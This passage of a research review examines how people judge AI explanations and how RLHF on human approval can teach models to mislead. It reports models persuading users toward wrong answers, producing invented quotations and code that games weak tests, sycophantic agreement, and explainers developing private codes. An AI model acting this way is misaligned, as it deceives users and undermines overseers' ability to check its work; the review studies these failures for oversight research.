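Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts to rate good and bad explanations, with and without neuroscience. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, who liked good explanations less when they included it.

This result has held up fairly well. In an online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings mainly among people with less expertise, but found no evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a small but reliable effect among laypeople. However, the effect depends on the material. In a classroom study, 887 students each rated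 one explanation of the curse of knowledge, and adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2.

It may be more worrying for overseers that people penalised the bad explanations so little. In the online study, the bad explanations explained nothing, yet they averaged 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.89 for the good ones. Even some experts gave bad explanations a 2 or a 3.

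*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other things that people like in an explanation whether or not it is accurate, including extra causes and labels that name the phenomenon without explaining it. This preference for labels could affect how people read interpretability results, since a feature label such as "deception" may seem to explain why a model lied.

### Ease of reading

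People may also take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements that each placed a city in a country. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out from the white background, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged the clearly visible statements true more often, although a statement's colour is not evidence of whether it is true.

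The effect of contrast on truth judgments was only about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2024), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, ran two online studies with statements shown in high or low contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. When they combined their results with those of earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck found that the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

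The evidence for repetition is stronger. A meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found that repeating a statement made people judge it truer by about half a standard deviation, so familiarity may matter more than legibility.

None of these experiments used explanations. Language models usually write fluently whether or not what they write is true, so readers who relied on fluency could not tell the models' good explanations from their bad ones. But the studies of coloured text are poor evidence that readers do rely on fluency.

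### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked whether each text contained various kinds of error, including factual mistakes. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

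The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive texts. They marked more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language hardly changed the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors.

Overall impressions seem to influence judgements about specific errors too. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked these responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither quality depends on what the user asked.

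The researchers knew what they were looking for when they checked the texts, which may have somewhat biased their error counts. The models also date from 2023. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who reads a model's statements about itself or the answers of activation oracles, which can be worded with complete confidence even when they are wrong.

### Overrating one's own understanding

A reader may accept an explanation because it seems to make sense, without noticing how much is missing. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) studied a related mistake people make about their own knowledge. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism,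 and read an expert's explanation.

Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. The researchers call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Later studies found the illusion in children and in novice and expert adults. Meyers and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining one thing can also expose people's overconfidence about unrelated things. Part of any fall in ratings could be regression to the mean, where unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises this concern about a related effect, in which non-experts tend to overrate their skills. But regression to the mean would not obviously lower ratings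 more for zips than for films.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* also suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that the problem will grow as access becomes easier. This is not an experimental result. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated knowledge they already had, so their results do not show how people judge an explanation they have just read from a model.

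The work suggests checking whether an overseer has understood an explanation by asking them to explain the model's behaviour step by step or to predict its answer to an edited prompt. This could reveal gaps in their understanding, whereas asking how clear the explanation was would only measure whether they feel they understand it.

### Explanations that fit what people believe

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that people are more likely to accept explanations that match their expectations or beliefs. Language models tend to agree with their users, which would make such explanations common. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't test this argument, but it is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain even their own decisions by judging which causes seem plausible.

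The best evidence here on prior belief comes from people who disagreed with a model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had assigned the model an answer to argue for and told it to be as persuasive as possible.

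In the first two experiments, the early conversations were about questions that students had answered very confidently. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with a student in the first conversation, it changed the student's mind 84% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 57% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. In the last conversation, which was about a question the student had been very unsure of, the model was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

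Students resisted false arguments better when they had a confident belief to compare them with. Those who were confidently right may also have known relevant facts that the others lacked, so knowledge rather than confidence may have protected them. The comparison leaves out conversations in which GPT-4.5 agreed with the student, so it does not show whether people check explanations less carefully when they agree with them.

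Confidence did not fully protect people either. In a third experiment, each student's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). GPT-4.5 still persuaded 42% of students to accept the wrong answer. When students saw only a message saying the wrong answer was correct, 17% accepted it. Much of the model's influence therefore came from the conversation, not just from students' trust in AI.

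### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people would stop believing an adviser that kept giving wrong answers. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In one experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and in another they did not. The table shows how often the adviser changed a student's answer in the fifth conversation:

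| Adviser's record | Students saw the correct answers | Students did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Feedback made students less willing to follow a bad adviser, but an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded most of them. Without feedback, an adviser's record had no measurable effect on whether students followed its advice.

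The two columns come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern for questions that students had been sure about. With feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 21% of students in conversation, and the always-right one persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

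Students' trust in advisers started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first and to gain trust in good advisers. In a fourth experiment, students followed advice from language models more often than advice from other people (83% versus 65%).

The researchers told GPT-4.5 to mislead people, so it may have been more persuasive than a model that gives a wrong answer by mistake. The students in the first three experiments all came from psychology courses at one university. But they were in a similar position to many real users, who ask models about things they don't know and may never find out whether the answer was right.

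### Explanations and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same for language models answering general knowledge questions, though sources and visible inconsistencies made people less likely to rely on wrong answers.

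More agreement is not necessarily bad if acceptance of right answers rises more than acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues set out to measure both.

In one experiment, participants who had finished high school judged whether answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were correct. The answers were to eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, and four were wrong. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

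The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning, and a third saw a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth group saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments both for and against it, all written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.

Palod and colleagues report the share of right answers that participants accepted, and the share of accepted answers that were right, called precision. Because half of all the answers were wrong, these two numbers determine how many wrong answers participants accepted:

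wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

With the answer alone, for example, this is 60.9% × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or about 53%.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
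| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper's abstract makes stronger claims than these results support. It describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but uninformative, and arguments for and against as the only condition that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But R1's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2, and people who read it judged the answers as accurately as those who read the arguments for and against. Even the one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

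Palod and colleagues also define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47% among people who saw no explanation and between 41% and 44% in the other groups. The researchers attribute the higher figure to participants' limited knowledge, which made it hard to judge an answer without an explanation. That is reasonable, but it also means the explanations reduced false trust on average.

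The samples are too small to support many firm conclusions. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 7 points. The 5-point increase in accepted wrong answers with the one-sided argument and the 6-point reduction with arguments on both sides could easily be due to chance. The only differences more than twice their standard errors are the increases in accepted right answers with the full reasoning and with the one-sided argument, and both barely pass that threshold. The real uncertainty is greater because each person made eight related judgements.

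### Arguments for and against

Showing people arguments for and against an answer is still a promising remedy. People who read both sides accepted 57% of answers overall, the same as people who saw no explanation. People who read a one-sided argument accepted 66%. So the opposing arguments did not simply make people suspicious of everything. If the result holds in a larger study, they made people slightly more selective.

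Palod and colleagues compare the method to peer review, where reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides. A human reviewer can say that a paper has no serious flaw, but DeepSeek-V3 had to produce reasons why an answer might be wrong even when it was right. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, without evidence that R1 had made them. An objection identifying a specific faulty step would be more useful and easier for a reader to check.

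Showing arguments on both sides may also help some readers more than others. Among participants who thought they could solve a problem given more time, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 64% with arguments on both sides. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80% and 62%. These subgroups are even smaller than the main ones, so the apparent harm to the second group may not be real. But Palod and colleagues also cite Bo and colleagues (2025), who found that several ways of discouraging over-reliance on language models reduced it but did not help people rely on the models more appropriately.

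Arguments for and against an answer may help people judge it, but they do not show how the model reached it. DeepSeek-V3 received the problem and R1's answer but none of R1's reasoning.

### Beliefs about how the model reached its answer

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. This question comes closer to measuring faithfulness than their others do. Participants said yes 83% of the time for one-sided arguments, 72% for arguments for and against, 64% for summaries and 57% for the full reasoning.

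The one-sided arguments therefore did best, although the model that wrote them had no information about how R1 had reached its answers. The arguments were not necessarily false. In the integral example, the argument used the same symmetry rule and integration method as R1's reasoning, but any match came from the problem having a standard solution. R1's own reasoning may not have been fully faithful either, but it could at least have influenced the answer.

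Some participants may have thought they were being asked whether they understood the solution. The one-sided arguments were also limited to 250 words, while the full reasoning could be long and repetitive. That may be why people preferred the arguments, but it would not make them better evidence of what R1 did.

This feeling of understanding was closely linked to acceptance. People accepted 87% of answers when they found R1's full reasoning helpful, compared with 36% when they did not. Their judgements were also less accurate when they found it helpful (56% correct, compared with 67%). Finding the reasoning helpful may have led people to accept the answer, or people who already believed the answer may have been more likely to find the reasoning helpful.

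A few other studies measure what people believe about how a model reaches its answers. Palod and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues (2024) found people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones when they saw each on its own. Studies by Tutek and colleagues and by Chen, Zhong and colleagues also found only weak links between people's ratings of explanations and how the models behaved.

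The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment also had trouble working out why their adviser was wrong. Even after seeing the correct answers, those with the always-wrong adviser could not distinguish ordinary mistakes from the true cause, which was that someone had told the adviser to argue for wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated mistakes 5.7 and the instruction 5.9 as possible causes.

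Feedback on a model's process is much harder to give than feedback on its answers. Auditors could practise on models in which researchers have planted the causes of certain behaviours, then find out which explanations had misled them. However, this would teach them only about the kinds of cause that researchers know how to plant.

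## Training on human approval

When developers train a model on people's ratings, the raters' mistakes can also affect what it learns. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, because asking people to rate every response during training would cost too much. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

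A common type of reward model gives each response a score r and assumes that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training then changes the probability of each response in proportion to e^(βr). The number β is larger when training pursues reward more strongly and smaller when it keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. If only two responses are possible, these rules combine into

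odds of A after training = odds before × (share who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)^β

Suppose a model can explain an answer with either a polished but false account or an awkward but true one, and it initially writes the polished one 20% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer the polished account, a β of 5 raises its share to about 65%, and a β of 10 raises it to about 94%. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead the model to give the false account most of the time. This requires no intent to deceive, because the calculation does not include whether an account is true. Raters cannot see how the model reached its answer, so they can penalize a false account only if the text reveals that it is false.

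*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that an idealised form of RLHF makes an unwanted behaviour more common if that behaviour tends to occur in responses that already earn high rewards. The effect is small if the model almost never behaved that way before RLHF.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. In a reading task, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on users' preferences between chatbots.

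In a programming task, a DeepSeek model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest available tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with the full story and three minutes per answer, and 10 programmers judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

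| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases.

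Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the programmers relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, a program passed every test the programmer wrote but only 27% of the full test set.

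The judges spent at least as much time on the outputs from after training, so they had not become careless. A classifier that read a model's activations had been nearly perfect at detecting bad code from a model with a planted flaw, but it did little better than guessing on these programs.

### A dispute about the set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found two problems with the reading task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model received only the first 482. GPT-4o judged that 86–89% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not check quotations and could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

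Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that can read longer texts. They also changed the prompts and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%.

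When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains much of the model's failure to improve, but the choice of model or prompts must also have contributed to the original result.

The original researchers replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer and the researchers wanted a reward model with the same weakness. They added that many companies shorten texts during training to save computing power, and that the researchers themselves had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention these choices and presents the training as standard practice. They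 also point out that the design was based on earlier work in which judges who could not read the story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened stories. People do approve long answers without checking them, and a reward model trained on their choices will favor such answers too. But someone who asks a model about a document normally gives it the whole document. A model that cannot find the answer in a shortened story can earn more reward only by arguing better, so shortening the stories made the result much more likely.

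The original study tested real people and showed that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward is a poor guide to correctness. Chandna and colleagues show that better information led to a more accurate model on one task with one kind of reward model. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the improved model's remaining mistakes are.

Those mistakes could be harder to spot even though there are fewer of them. Suppose people accepted 47% of wrong answers before the improved training and 70% afterwards, as in the original study. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the wrong answers they accepted would fall from 24% of all answers to 20%, even though they would be worse at catching any particular mistake.

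The programming result is less affected. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Both teams studied whether answers were correct, so neither measured faithfulness.

### Agreeing with the user

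Developers have more evidence about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. This is a different fault from giving a false explanation. For example, if a model endorses a user's mistaken diagnosis, its explanation is faithful if it admits that it was following the user's opinion, but unfaithful if it cites symptoms that had no influence on its answer.

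Sycophancy shows how a preference among raters gets into a model. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether reward models had learned this preference. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

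The reward models therefore favoured correction more often than agreement. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, having more responses to choose from increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Averaging over all questions would hide that increase. The 30–40% is a rough estimate of the problem in practice, because the researchers had told the model whether to agree or correct, and its spontaneous responses might score differently.

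Raters may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second cause is strongest when people rate responses to their own questions, but they did not test this.

Users of a deployed chatbot are in that position. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI said the training had given too much weight to short-term signals of what people preferred. This is a company's diagnosis of its own product, not a controlled experiment, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to blame its training if something else was at fault. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice. They doubt only that the reading experiment shows how often this happens when developers hire people to rate responses.

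Sycophancy is easier to correct than unfaithfulness. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = original reward − λ × agreement with the false belief

They derive the smallest λ that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. Applying this penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be difficult when the agreement is only implied, but the evidence is in the conversation. A similar penalty for unfaithful explanations would require a way to determine how the model reached its answer.

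### Whether AI raters would do better

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human ratings with written rules or feedback from other models. An AI rater doesn't get tired and can read a 5,000-token story in full. But an AI rater that sees only the explanation has the same problem as a human rater.

AI raters also have their own weaknesses. Some of the best recent evidence comes from research proposals. Readers often have to judge these, like explanations, without being able to check them. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers confidently scored one clearly higher than the other.

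The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been little better than guessing. Almost all the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests does not guarantee good judgement of proposals.

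The comparison favours people somewhat, because Baig and colleagues kept the pairs on which researchers were most likely to agree. Agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions and filtering, and agreement doesn't show that they were right about which proposal would work. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

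*SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models were biased towards approving research proposals. It asked them to judge whether proposals were sound and compared their answers with experts' judgements of 327 of the proposals. On average, the models approved 91% of the sound proposals but also 65% of the unsound ones, so their approval multiplied the odds that a proposal was sound by only 1.4. Prompting the models to judge more harshly cut their approval of unsound proposals to 15%. But their overall score rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so they must also have rejected many more of the sound ones.

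Neither test asked models to judge explanations of another model's behaviour, so both are only indirect evidence about AI raters of explanations.

### Rewarding correct predictions

A developer could avoid asking any rater how good an explanation seems, and use counterfactual simulatability as the reward instead. The explanation would then earn reward only for improving a reader's predictions of the model's answers to edited inputs:

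reward = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

In the ibuprofen example, the explanation citing kidney disease would lose reward even if it sounded sensible, because the model gives the same advice without the disease.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers and working programs instead of apparent quality. Accuracy improved and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less, which gives some reason for optimism about checkable rewards. But this kind of reward doesn't depend on a model's arguments, so it removes the pressure to persuade without teaching the model to explain itself. As a result, the reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing and left many people unsure.

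An explanation rewarded for helping a reader make predictions could still score well without being faithful. It could teach the reader about the subject or give away the answer to the next question. If the reader is a model trained together with the explainer, the two could develop a private code, as some natural language autoencoders have. Developers could limit these problems by using readers that took no part in the training and by keeping the edits secret until the explanation is finished.

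The reward also has to penalize explanations for citing causes that made no difference. After Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on measured edits, the model cited a user's opinion almost as often when the opinion had not mattered as when it had. A reward that counted only the cases where the opinion had mattered would score this as a success.
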